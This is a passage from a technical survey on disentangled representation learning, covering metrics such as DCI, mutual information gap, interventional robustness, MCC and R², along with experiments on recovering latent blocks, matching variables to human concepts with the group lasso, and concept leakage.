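DCI's disentanglement score, unlike the mutual information gap, allows a factor to occupy several variables as long as each variable concerns only that factor. Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) use this difference to explain their results in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their model, which learns groups of latent variables, had the highest disentanglement score of the five models they compared but the third-highest mutual information gap.

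We can also compute mutual information for a whole block. For the diagonal encoder, {M₁, M₂} contains all the information about x and y while {M₃} contains none, so every gap becomes 1. Chen and colleagues note that their measure extends to latent variables with several dimensions as long as mutual information can be estimated, which gets harder as blocks grow.

### The interventional robustness score

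Suter and colleagues defined their score for groups of variables from the start. It is based on EMPIDA, which appeared earlier in the proof that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. Let L be a group of latent variables, I the factors it should reflect and J the factors it should ignore. EMPIDA(L | I, J) is then the largest shift in the average reading of L that changing J can cause while I stays fixed, averaged over the settings of I. The interventional robustness score (IRS) divides it by the largest shift that occurs when nothing is fixed:

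IRS(L | I, J) = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | ∅, all factors).

Let x, y and size s each range from −1 to 1. In the diagonal encoder, when x is fixed and y varies, M₁ can move up to 0.71 from its average. When nothing is fixed, it can move up to 1.41, so the single-variable score is 0.5. For the block {M₁, M₂}, when x and y are fixed and s varies, neither M₁ nor M₂ moves, so the score is 1. The same block scores 0.59 in the mixed encoder.

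Researchers can estimate the score from labelled pictures without intervening on anything:

1. Group the pictures by the values of I and average the readings in each group.
2. Split each group by the values of J and average the readings in each part.
3. Record the largest distance between a part's average and its group's average.
4. Average these distances over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

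Scoring by the worst case exposes problems that scores based on averages can hide. Suter and colleagues describe a latent variable whose average value rose almost linearly with an object's size. It ranked in the top 18% of variables by importance and the top third by mutual information. But its value also shifted considerably when the object moved or turned, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness.

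However, the worst case can only include combinations that occur in the data. In the earlier example of the two 3D printers, each colour group contains only one shape. A latent variable that detects hearts therefore does not change within a group, so its estimated score for "colour" is a perfect 1.

### Measuring D1 and D2 separately

None of these scores directly tests whether a person could anticipate the readings. The September 2023 preprint of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* considers two ways to include D2. One is linear DCI, which rescales all values to between 0 and 1, fits a linear regressor that favours small coefficients, and applies the disentanglement formula to the coefficients. If a linear regressor predicts each factor accurately and each latent variable contributes to only one factor, both D1 and D2 hold for single variables.

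The converse is false. Suppose a factor g takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and the latent variable is m = exp(g). Then m rises with g, so it satisfies D2, but the best straight line from m to g explains only 79% of the variance in g.

The preprint prefers to measure D1 and D2 separately. IRS, DCI-ES or the mutual information gap can measure D1 and match latent variables to factors. For D2, the preprint suggests changing one factor from g to g′ while the others stay fixed, and comparing the distances

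|g − g′|² and ‖E[M | do(G ← g)] − E[M | do(G ← g′)]‖².

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if pairs that are farther apart in the factor are always farther apart in the readings.

This test can also give a low score to a map that always rises. With m = exp(g), the values 0 and 2 are farther apart in g than 3 and 4, but their readings differ by only 6.4, compared with 34.5 for 3 and 4. Over all ten pairs of the five values, the correlation is 0.71.

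The table shows the results of the test on maps from earlier sections. Variables A, B and C are the invented readings for the six dSprites sizes. For the twist (the rotation by 5r² radians), an object moves from x = 1.0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with y = 0.

| Map | Could a person anticipate it? | Rank correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal encoder, position block | Yes | 1.00 |
| Variable A (always rises) | Yes | 0.97 |
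| exp(g) | Yes | 0.71 |
| Twist, position block | No | 0.08 |
| Variable C (falls, then rises) | No | −0.08 |
| Variable B (shuffled) | No | −0.37 |

Despite its problem with exponentials, the distance test separates the predictable maps from the others in this small set. It also works for rotated blocks, because rotation preserves distances. A rank correlation between g and m themselves would be 1 for the exponential, but it has no obvious counterpart for blocks, since points in a plane have no single order. The distance test also depends on units. In a block that stores position as distance and angle, switching the angle from radians to degrees multiplies the angle's contribution to the squared distance by about 3,300.

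Block alignment allows concepts to depend on one another. Marconato and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no existing metric suited such concepts, and left the problem to future work. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for D1, because the group version of IRS is exactly 1 whenever a latent block depends only on its own factors, even if some factors cause others. But scores below 1 are a problem, because Suter and colleagues' method of estimating interventions from ordinary data assumes that factors do not cause one another. Combinations of factors that are missing from the data are also a problem.

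### Predicting one block from another

Papers that test identifiability theorems usually report different scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) defines it, pairs each factor with a different latent variable so as to make the total correlation as large as possible:

MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(Gᵢ, M_π(i))|,

where d is the number of factors and π is the best pairing. With independent factors of equal variance, the diagonal encoder scores 0.80. MCC suits theorems that promise to recover individual variables.

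Theorems about blocks call for the coefficient of determination, R². A regressor predicts the true block G_B from the learned block M_B, and

R² = 1 − Σ‖g − ĝ‖² / Σ‖g − ḡ‖²,

where ĝ is the prediction and ḡ the average. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses both scores on one model: MCC for variables that should be recoverable one at a time, and R² for a block that is recoverable only as a whole. The regressor has to be nonlinear if the theorem allows any invertible map inside the block.

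Acartürk and colleagues use the same idea for the active block, the factors that their interventions affect. Their "active predictability" is the R² for predicting the true active factors from the learned active block with kernel ridge regression, a flexible nonlinear method. They compare it with the R² for predicting the same factors from all the latent variables and from the compressed image features that the encoder receives. If R² drops from the features to the full set of latent variables, the encoder lost information. If it drops from the full set to the active block, some of the information is in latent variables outside that block.

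High active predictability shows that a block contains its own factors, but the block may also contain others. Suppose one latent variable stores size in its first decimal place and position in the later ones, so an object of size 0.7 at position 0.25 gives the variable a value of 0.725. Dropping the later decimals recovers the size exactly. A sufficiently flexible regressor would therefore achieve an R² of 1 for size, even though moving the object changes the variable's value.

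A matrix of R² values fixes this problem. Each row is a learned block, each column is a true block, and each entry shows how well the learned block predicts the true one. If the true blocks are independent, perfect separation gives 1 in the matching entries and 0 elsewhere. The variable in the example would also have an R² near 1 for position, which would reveal the leak. Dedicated leakage scores build on similar comparisons.

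If the entries of such a matrix come from a flexible regressor, however, they don't show whether a map is complicated. The regressor learns to undo whatever the encoder did, so with enough data its R² is near 1 for both the twist and the diagonal encoder. A linear regressor does distinguish them. For positions spread evenly over a disc of radius 2, its R² is 1 for the diagonal encoder and 0.01 for the twist. But its R² is also reduced for the exponential and for polar coordinates, even though many people can follow those maps.

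Comparing regressors of different capacities, as the explicitness metric does, is probably the best of these options because it shows how complicated the inverse map has to be. But a tree's depth measures difficulty for a computer, and studies with people are needed to find out whether a person can anticipate the readings.

### Correlated blocks predict each other

The zeros in an ideal R² matrix depend on the concepts being independent. Suppose size and brightness follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and two latent blocks copy them exactly.

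| Learned block | R² for size | R² for brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of size | 1 | 0.64 |
| Copy of brightness | 0.64 | 1 |

The separation is perfect, but each block explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the other factor. Large objects are likely to be bright, so a block that copies size also carries information about brightness. A researcher who expected each block to explain none of the variance in the other factor would wrongly conclude that the encoder had mixed the blocks.

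A better question is whether the learned block says anything about brightness that the true size does not. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, express this as

I(M_B; other factors | G_B) = 0.

Once G_B is known, the learned block should add no information about the other factors. In the example, a regressor given the true size predicts brightness with an R² of 0.64, and adding the latent variable, a copy of size, does not improve this. If the latent variable were size plus brightness, adding it would raise the R² to 1.

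Almudévar and Ortega combine this condition with others into two scores. Minimality is the share of the information in a latent variable that concerns its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the information about the factor that the latent variable contains:

minimality = I(M; G) / I(M; X) and sufficiency = I(M; G) / I(G; X),

where X is the picture. The method takes the best-matching factor for each variable and the best-matching variable for each factor, then averages. In practice, it sorts continuous values into bins. If the picture fully determines both M and G, the denominators are simply the entropies of M and G.

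In their example, a banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow and almost never red. To put numbers on this, suppose that half the fruits are banana-shaped, half are yellow, and 90% have both properties or neither. One latent variable copies shape perfectly and another copies colour perfectly. Each contains 1 bit about its own property, but also 0.53 bits about the other. The mutual information gap is therefore only 0.47, whereas minimality and sufficiency are both 1.

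Minimality also falls when a variable responds to something outside the list of factors, such as a shadow, even if nobody has labelled the shadows. In a test with artificial representations, it was the only compared score that responded to such information. On 36 trained encoders for each of three image sets, it also agreed with the interventional robustness score more consistently than the alternatives did.

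### Should a score change when only the data change?

Almudévar and Ortega argue that a fixed mixture of factors should score higher as the factors become more dependent. If yellow fruits are nearly always banana-shaped, a "shape" variable that also responds to colour still contains mostly information about shape. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that a score should instead depend only on the encoder, not on correlations between the factors.

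The second requirement is the right one for alignment because D1 concerns what happens when somebody paints a banana blue, and a variable that responds to colour will change no matter how rare blue bananas are. Minimality is useful for judging how much a representation reveals about its factors in ordinary data, but a high value is weak evidence for D1 when the factors are strongly dependent.

MCC fails the same requirement. If an encoder outputs the blends M₁ = 2x + y and M₂ = x + 2y, MCC is 0.89 when x and y are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, even though the encoder is the same. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues observed MCC values as high as 0.97 in tests on artificial encoders that mixed all the factors. R² was stable under such correlations, but it cannot distinguish linear mixing from separation.

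They also tested encoders that omitted factors. MCC scores only the matched pairs, so it stayed at 1 even when only one of the ten factors remained. When the factors were independent, R² fell in proportion to the number omitted. When they were correlated, it fell by less because the regressor could partly predict the missing factors from the others. A block can therefore have a high R² for a concept it lacks if it contains a related one.

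Block disentanglement is also hard to measure when a physical law makes one factor redundant. In a circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a representation that includes current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. When one factor depended on two others in this way, none of the scores tested could distinguish omitting the redundant factor from omitting an informative one.

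Spreading a factor over several variables lowered MCC but left DCI's disentanglement score near 1. MCC was about 0.85 when each factor was stored as a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 with ten variables per factor. But for encoders that mixed all the factors, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as latent variables were added, so a larger representation can score higher without separating the factors any better.

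### Labels, blocks and sample sizes

All these scores need labels, but not the same ones.

| Score | Labels it needs | How the blocks are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DCI by block | Every factor, for every picture | The researcher groups the rows and columns |
| Mutual information gap | Every factor, usually in discrete values | Single variables by default |
| Interventional robustness | Every factor, in enough combinations | The researcher specifies L, I and J |
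| Distance test | Pictures that differ in one factor only | A separate measurement of D1 supplies the matches |
| Block R² | The factors in the block being predicted | The model's design fixes the learned block |
| Active predictability | The factors in the active block | The researcher reserves as many latent variables as the block has factors |
| Minimality and sufficiency | Every factor of interest, but not nuisances such as shadows | The researcher groups the variables |

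The choice of blocks can determine the result, since D1 holds trivially when everything shares one block. Choosing the blocks after looking at the importance matrix causes a milder version of this problem, since one can merge any two blocks that turn out to be mixed. Evaluators should therefore use the person's concepts to fix the factor blocks before computing any score.

A model can learn its latent groups without labels, but these groups may not match human concepts. Essalih and colleagues gave their model only a maximum number of groups, and in their test, one of the groups it learned combined an object's hue and shape with the colour of the floor.

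Large blocks also need more data. With 20 bins per variable, a block of two variables has 400 cells and a block of five has 3.2 million, most of which would be empty in any realistic dataset. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that their method becomes unworkable for high-dimensional factors or representations.

MCC has a different problem with small samples. If there are many latent variables and few labelled examples, some variable will correlate with each factor by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues computed MCC for representations made of pure noise, and it reached 0.83 when there were half as many latent variables as examples. They consider MCC unreliable once the number of variables exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples. A language model with 4,096 variables per layer would need more than 40,000 labelled examples to stay below that limit, but a typical evaluation has a few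 hundred. R² stayed near zero for noise throughout. They recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the trained representation's score.

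## Experiments on recovering blocks and matching them to concepts

Before a block can be scored, an encoder has to gather the right information into it (recovery), and someone has to work out which concept it belongs to (matching). Researchers have mostly tested these two steps in separate experiments. Nearly all of the experiments use data generated by a computer program, so the true factors are known exactly.

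### Concentrating a robot's state in six variables

Acartürk and colleagues tested their block-recovery method on a simulated robot arm with six moving joints. Two virtual cameras film the arm from different sides because a single camera misses some of the movement. Only the joint angles change, while the lighting, background and cameras stay fixed.

Their identifiability theorem assumes independent samples and interventions that leave some factors untouched, but the videos satisfy neither assumption. A controller moves the arm from a random starting pose towards a goal. Each of six collections of 4,000 short trajectories emphasises one joint, whose goal is at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees) from where it started, while the goals for the other joints are less than 0.05 radians (3 degrees) away.

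Training has three stages:

1. An autoencoder compresses each picture of 128 by 128 pixels into 64 numbers, which makes 128 for the two cameras.
2. For each collection, a classifier learns to tell frames in the first half of a trajectory from frames in the second half. The gradient of its output serves as an estimate of the score difference.
3. A second autoencoder turns the compressed pictures into latent variables, of which the researchers designate the first six as the active block. It has to rebuild the compressed pictures while keeping a penalty small.

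The penalty is

λ Σ (E|dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾|)²,

where dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the entry for latent variable j in the score difference for collection k, and the sum covers all the collections and all the variables outside the block. It is zero if the changes between the two halves of the trajectories affect only the block. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with accurate rebuilding.

The table shows how well a flexible regressor predicts the joint angles from the block and from all the latent variables.

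| Latent variables | Penalty weight λ | R² from the block of six | R² from all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

With 32 latent variables and no penalty, information about the joints is spread over the whole representation, and the six designated variables give an R² of only 0.23. A penalty weight of 50 raises this to 0.61, close to the 0.67 that all 32 variables give together. The result hardly changes when each collection emphasises two joints instead of one.

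The penalty also destroys some information. Without it, the 32 variables predict the angles as well as the compressed pictures do (0.77), so the drop to 0.67 occurs in the second autoencoder. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences in the table, such as the one between weights of 50 and 100, may be due to chance.

This experiment tests whether information can be concentrated in a block, which is less than block disentanglement requires. The six collections together emphasise all six joints, so the active block contains every factor that varies and no other factor could leak into it. The R² values also don't show whether the 26 remaining variables still carry information about the joints. An encoder with only six latent variables would concentrate everything in six variables without any penalty, but the smallest representation that Acartürk and colleagues tried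 had eight. A more informative test would emphasise three of the joints and check that the block does not predict the other three.

### Estimating joint angles with few labels

Acartürk and colleagues also ran an easier experiment that satisfies the stricter assumptions of earlier theorems. They drew 10,000 poses at random and, for each joint, made two altered versions of every pose by resetting that joint and leaving the others unchanged. They aimed to recover each joint angle in its own latent variable. They compared the result with RoboPEPP, a system that learns to predict joint angles from labelled pictures. The table gives the mean squared error in square radians.

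| Joint | Without training labels | RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | RoboPEPP, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.011 |

The paper describes its method as comparable to RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels (about 6,500 poses). This is fair for joints 1, 2 and 6, but the unlabelled method does worse on joint 4 and clearly worse on joints 3 and 5. Its typical error is about 7 degrees for joint 2 and 27 degrees for joint 3. The variable for joint 3 has a correlation of 0.63 with the true angle, so it accounts for only about 40% of the variance. Acartürk and colleagues suggest that resetting joints 3 and 5 changes the pictures less, which makes the classification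 harder.

Only the training was done without labels. A latent variable may recover an angle on a different scale, so the researchers used 1,000 labelled samples to fit a scale and a shift for each joint before measuring the error. Even if we count these labels, the method compares well with the 1% version of RoboPEPP, which used about 1,300 labelled poses and had a higher error on every joint. Calibrating with only 100 samples made little difference, giving errors of 0.079 for joint 1 and 0.227 for joint 3, for example.

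So few labels are enough partly because the training objective ties the first latent variable to the pictures in which joint 1 was reset, the second to those in which joint 2 was reset, and so on. Anyone who knows which joint was reset in each set of pictures can therefore name the variables without searching for the right one.

In another version, the program made some joint angles depend on others. Joint 3, for instance, mostly followed joint 2. The errors fell for five of the six joints, but this does not necessarily mean that dependence makes recovery easier. For joint 6, the error fell from 0.080 to 0.070, but the correlation with the true angle also fell, from 0.88 to 0.76. The angle probably varied less in this version, so even a poor estimate had a small error.

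### Letting the model form its own blocks

The robot study fixes the size of the block in advance. Essalih and colleagues let the model decide how many blocks to use and how large to make them, up to a maximum number. Their autoencoder treats the latent values as a large table with a row for each picture and a column for each latent variable. It sorts the rows into clusters of pictures and the columns into blocks of variables at the same time. If picture i is in cluster k and variable j is in block l, the model assumes that

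Mᵢⱼ ~ N(μₖₗ, σ²ₖₗ),

so all the values for one cluster and one block come from the same bell-shaped distribution. Training alternates between improving the encoder and updating the two groupings.

This rule groups two variables if they have similar averages and spreads in each cluster of pictures. The rule is not defined in terms of generative factors. It reliably groups variables that the decoder ignores, since these all have similar statistics, but it can also group variables for different factors if their statistics are similar.

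The researchers first tested the clusters of pictures on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The clusters matched the ten digits for 75% of the test images, a lower share than specialised clustering models achieve. They then tested the blocks on the 3D Shapes Dataset, using a model with 15 latent variables and at most six blocks. One learned block controlled only the object's orientation, another only its size, and a third, with two variables, only the colour of the wall. A fourth contained unused variables. But another block mixed the object's colour and shape with the colour of the floor.

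Averaged over ten training runs, the model's DCI disentanglement score was 0.90, against 0.85 for the best of four comparison models. Its completeness (0.78) and informativeness (0.99) were both about the same as the best of the comparison models. Its mutual information gap was 0.45, against 0.62 for the best of the comparison models. The lead in disentanglement is smaller than the spread between runs (0.11). It may also be partly due to the model's larger representation, since the comparison models had ten latent variables each and this score can rise when variables are added.

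All of these scores rate single variables, so none measures the quality of the learned blocks. In the mixed block, each variable might respond to only one factor, which would give a high disentanglement score even though the block as a whole cannot be named. The maximum of six blocks equals the number of factors in the dataset, so it was not a neutral choice, and nobody would know that number for photographs.

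### Finding the variable that matches a concept

The blocks that such a model forms are not labelled with concepts. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how to match latent variables to concepts using a few labelled examples when interventions on the factors are not possible. They start with a pretrained encoder and assume that it separates the factors, so D1 holds from the start. They then need to find out which variable reflects which concept and how to convert one into the other. Their alignment map runs from the latent variables M to the concepts C, whereas that of Marconato, Passerini and Teso runs from C to M.

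An obvious approach is to compute the correlation between every variable and every concept. This can miss a relation that is not a straight line, and it doesn't extend naturally to blocks. Fokkema and colleagues instead predict each concept Cᵢ from all the latent variables at once:

Cᵢ = φ(M₁)·β¹ + φ(M₂)·β² + … + φ(M_d)·βᵈ + noise.

Here φ turns a reading into a list of p features, and βʲ contains the p coefficients for variable j. If φ leaves the reading unchanged, p = 1 and the map is linear. If φ consists of splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, the map can follow a curve. The researcher decides how complicated the map can be by choosing φ.

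Only one variable should matter for each concept, which means that all but one of the groups βʲ should be zero. The group lasso, an established method in statistics, encourages this. With n labelled examples, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

(average squared error of the prediction) + λ√p (‖β¹‖ + ‖β²‖ + … + ‖βᵈ‖),

where ‖βʲ‖ is the length of the list βʲ. The second term penalises any use of a variable, and λ sets how strongly.

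When each variable has one feature and the readings are uncorrelated with unit variance, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. Suppose that ordinary regression gives "size" the coefficients 0.95, 0.08 and −0.03 for three latent variables. With λ = 0.2, they become 0.85, 0 and 0, so only the first variable remains. If each variable has several features, the penalty shrinks their coefficients as a group, so a variable either keeps its features or loses all of them.

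An assignment step then makes sure that two concepts never share a variable. Suppose the group lasso gives these lengths:

| Concept | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Brightness | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Considered separately, size and brightness would both be matched to variable 1. The assignment step instead chooses the complete matching with the greatest total length. Matching size to variable 1 and brightness to variable 2 gives a total of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, while the reverse gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the step chooses the first. Ten variables have 3.6 million possible matchings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

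### Kernels and blocks

Splines still limit the map to shapes that the chosen features can produce. The kernel version of the method removes this limit. A kernel κ(m, m′) measures how similar two readings are, for example e^(−|m − m′|), which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The contribution of variable j to the predicted concept is then

c₁κ(m, m₁) + c₂κ(m, m₂) + … + cₙκ(m, mₙ),

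where m₁ to mₙ are that variable's readings for the n labelled pictures. A new picture therefore gets a value that depends on the labelled pictures it resembles. The penalty and the assignment step work as before.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. The number of coefficients grows with the number of labels, so the researchers use a sample of the labelled pictures to keep the computation manageable. The guarantee is also weaker, because Fokkema and colleagues prove that the kernel version finds the correct matching as the number of labels goes to infinity, but don't give a number of labels that is enough.

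The group lasso extends to blocks of latent variables by putting the features of all variables in a block into one group. Larger groups get a heavier penalty, because a group with many coefficients can fit noise more easily. The theorem for single variables also applies to blocks, with small changes.

This is still narrower than block alignment because the blocks must be known in advance and each concept is a single number with its own block. If an encoder stores horizontal and vertical position in one block, the two coordinates cannot both be matched to it.

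The finite-feature version also transforms each variable in a block separately and adds the results. It therefore has trouble with polar coordinates, where the horizontal position x = r cos θ is a product. For objects spread evenly over a disc around the origin, with θ measured from 0 to 360 degrees, a linear map from r and θ explains none of the variance in x, while the best sum of a function of r and a function of θ explains 89%. A kernel that compares whole blocks can in principle represent the product exactly.

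### How many labels the theorem requires

The guarantee for the finite-feature version depends on how strongly the latent variables are correlated. With one feature per variable, the correlation between any two variables must not exceed 1/(14a) for some number a greater than 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the concept labels, d the number of variables, δ the accepted probability of failure and b the length of the smallest true coefficient group. The matching is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if λ is set as the theorem prescribes and

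n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²,

where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)) and E is slightly less than b/2.

Take 10 variables with one feature each, noise of 0.1, coefficients of 1, a = 2 and a 5% chance of failure.

1. c = 1 + 24/7 = 4.43, so c² = 19.6.
2. log(10/0.05) = log 200 = 5.30, so the bracket is 1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9.
3. E² is about 0.25, so n ≥ 64 × 19.6 × 0.01 × 49.9 / 0.25, which is about 2,500.

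The number of variables matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. Increasing it from 10 to 100 raises the number of labels required from about 2,500 to about 3,500. The choice of a matters much more, as the table shows for the same example.

| a | Largest correlation allowed | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 159,000 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 240 |

No value of a allows a correlation above 1/14, or about 0.07. Most human concepts are more strongly correlated than that. Foot length and body height certainly are, so the theorem does not cover an encoder that copies both exactly.

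The condition applies to correlations in the labelled sample, which makes it even stricter. Two independent variables still have a small correlation in any finite sample, typically around 0.02 with 2,500 examples. For ten independent variables, which form 45 pairs, the chance that every pair stays below 0.036 at that sample size is only about 3%. With randomly chosen pictures, the condition is likely to hold only after roughly 8,000 labels. A researcher could reduce this number by choosing which pictures to label, since the encoder's readings are available for every picture before labelling.

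### How many labels were enough in practice

The experiments needed far fewer labels. In the first set, Fokkema and colleagues generated up to 100 latent variables directly, without an encoder, and used known functions to turn them into concepts. The method found the correct matching over a wide range of settings. It still worked when the variables were correlated far more strongly than the theorem allows, although λ then had to be tuned carefully.

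A second set of experiments used trained encoders. The data had ten factors, which a random neural network mixed into 20 observed numbers. The encoders also received a record of the actions that influenced the factors. DMS-VAE relies on each action affecting only a few factors, while iVAE uses the actions without that assumption. The table shows the share of concepts matched to the wrong variable, which would be 90% for random guessing.

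| Encoder and matching method | 5 labels | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, linear group lasso | 25% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DMS-VAE, group lasso with splines | 36% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, linear group lasso | 78% | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| iVAE, ordinary correlation | 76% | 56% | 39% | 35% | 16% | 14% |

With DMS-VAE, 20 labels were enough for the linear method, and 100 were enough for every method tested. Splines need more labels than a linear map because they have more coefficients to estimate.

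With iVAE, 100 labels still left a fifth of the concepts mismatched. The data and the concepts were the same, so the difference comes from the encoder. Fokkema and colleagues note that matching is generally easier for encoders that separate the factors better. Matching can therefore need fifty times as many labels with a poor encoder.

For DMS-VAE, ordinary correlation did about as well as the group lasso (4% wrong with ten labels and none with 20). For iVAE, it still got 14% wrong with 10,000 labels, while the group lasso's error reached zero. This is probably because iVAE's variables blend several factors. A regression on all the variables at once can account for their overlap, but a correlation uses only one variable at a time.

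These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried eight values of λ for each number of labels and reported the best result. Someone with 20 labels and no access to the correct matching could not choose λ this way. Each "label" also gives the values of all ten concepts for one example, so 100 labels require 1,000 separate judgements.

The matched concepts can also be used as input to a classifier, as in a concept bottleneck model. Fokkema and colleagues compared the two approaches on randomly generated yes-or-no tasks. The first two rows of the table use the data with ten factors, and the last two use rendered pictures of objects.

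| Data and model | 20 labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, DMS-VAE with splines | 72% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
| Ten factors, concept bottleneck model | 60% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| Pictures, CITRIS-VAE with splines | 74% | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| Pictures, concept bottleneck model | 57% | 53% | 68% | 78% |

The bottleneck model has to learn everything from the labelled examples, so with only 100 it does little better than guessing. The other approach starts with an encoder already trained on several hundred thousand unlabelled examples in the first dataset. With 10,000 labels, the bottleneck model overtakes the other approach on the ten-factor data but not on the pictures.

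### The price of a simple map

The pictures come from Temporal Causal3DIdent, a sequence of 250,000 rendered images of an object such as a teapot, a cow or a dragon. The factors are the object's shape, its position in three dimensions, its rotation about two axes, the direction of a spotlight, and the colours of the object, the spotlight and the background. They influence one another over time. For example, the background colour affects the object's rotation in the next image, and the rotation affects the object's position.

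The encoder, CITRIS-VAE, describes each picture with 32 latent variables and assigns each of them to a factor. It learns from consecutive images and a record of which factors the program has just reset, which is a strong form of supervision. The paper's subtitle, "from data to concepts without interventions", is therefore accurate for the matching step but not for this encoder.

CITRIS-VAE already uses the record of interventions to determine which group of variables belongs to which factor. Fokkema and colleagues discarded this information and shuffled the variables to create a matching problem. They then sorted the 32 variables into groups by training a small network on each one to predict all the factors. Training these networks requires the true values of the factors, so the grouping also used labels.

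The simplicity of the map makes a large difference here. With 10,000 labels, the average R² for predicting a factor from its matched group was

- 0.44 with a linear map,
- 0.55 with splines,
- 0.65 with a neural network.

A person can follow a linear map of a few variables by adding up their weighted values. Splines are harder to follow, but each variable's contribution is a curve that a person could look up on a chart. The neural network has the best score but is the hardest for a person to simulate, and it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing time as the group lasso.

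Part of the gap may arise because six of the nine numerical factors are angles or colours on a colour wheel, which start again after a full turn. Suppose an encoder stores such an angle perfectly, as its cosine and sine, and the angles are spread evenly over the circle. The best linear map from these two values to the angle in degrees has an R² of only 0.61. The best sum of two curves, one for each value, reaches 0.75, and a network that combines the values can reach 1. A low score for the linear map therefore does not always mean that the representation is hard to understand, because people can read an angle from its cosine and sine together, as they do with a hand on a clock face. Fitting the linear map to the cosine and sine of the angle, instead of the angle itself, would remove this penalty.

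The circular factors are only part of the problem, since even the neural network leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. The encoder has probably lost or mixed some of the information, and more labels or a more flexible map would do little to fix that.

### Labels from a program and labels from people

With simulated data, researchers can tell exactly when a matching is wrong and why. Fokkema and colleagues could change the correlation between variables while holding everything else fixed, and trace the difference between DMS-VAE and iVAE to the encoders. With photographs, a mismatch might equally come from the encoder, the matching method or the labels.

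But the labels in these experiments are the exact values of the generative factors, whereas a person who judges size by eye makes mistakes. The number of labels that the theorem requires grows with the square of the noise. Raising the noise in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the requirement from 2,500 labels to about 63,000. The experiments suggest that far fewer labels would be needed in practice, but they do not show how quickly that number grows with the kind of errors people make.

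More labels do not help if the person's concept differs from the factor. For example, if someone consistently judges distant objects to be smaller, their concept of size depends on both physical size and distance. The group lasso would probably still match this concept to the variable for physical size, because it can match the concept to only one variable and that one has the larger coefficient. The matching would look successful even though the variable differs from what the person means by "size". The limitations that Fokkema and colleagues list include the assumptions that human concepts coincide with the causal variables and that the encoder separates the factors perfectly. Their theorems also do not cover yes-or-no concepts such as "has a bone spur", although a version of the method for such concepts worked well in their tests.

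Recovery is also harder outside a simulator. Acartürk and colleagues found that their method cannot recover a joint's angle if the joint is consistently hidden from the camera, so they needed the second camera. Their images also show only the arm. In a real workshop, people and other machines would move too, so the changes between the first and second halves of a video would no longer involve only the arm.

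## Experiments on information leaking between concepts

Some models, such as concept bottleneck models, use labelled examples to train each variable to represent a particular concept, so nobody has to match variables to concepts afterwards. But a variable can predict its own concept accurately and still carry information about others. This fault is called concept leakage, and it means that variables can be misaligned with their concepts even when their predictions are accurate.

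*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* illustrates leakage with a test on dSprites. A network learns to predict shape and size from fully labelled pictures in which every shape is centred. The frozen network then processes pictures with shapes near the edges. A new classifier receives only the network's outputs for shape and size, and must predict whether the object is closer to the top-right corner or the bottom-left one. The answer depends only on position, so if the classifier does better than chance, the outputs contain information about position.

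Training did not reward the network for storing position, because no task involved corners. But position never varied during training, so training also did not penalize a "size" variable that would change when the shape moved. D1 held for the training pictures and failed for the new ones.

### GlanceNets and unfamiliar pictures

The test comes from the 2022 paper in which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced GlanceNets. A GlanceNet encodes a picture in two groups of latent variables. It makes its decision from one group, which is meant to be interpretable, and uses the other only to rebuild the picture. The method combines concept labels with techniques from disentangled representation learning to align the interpretable group with human concepts.

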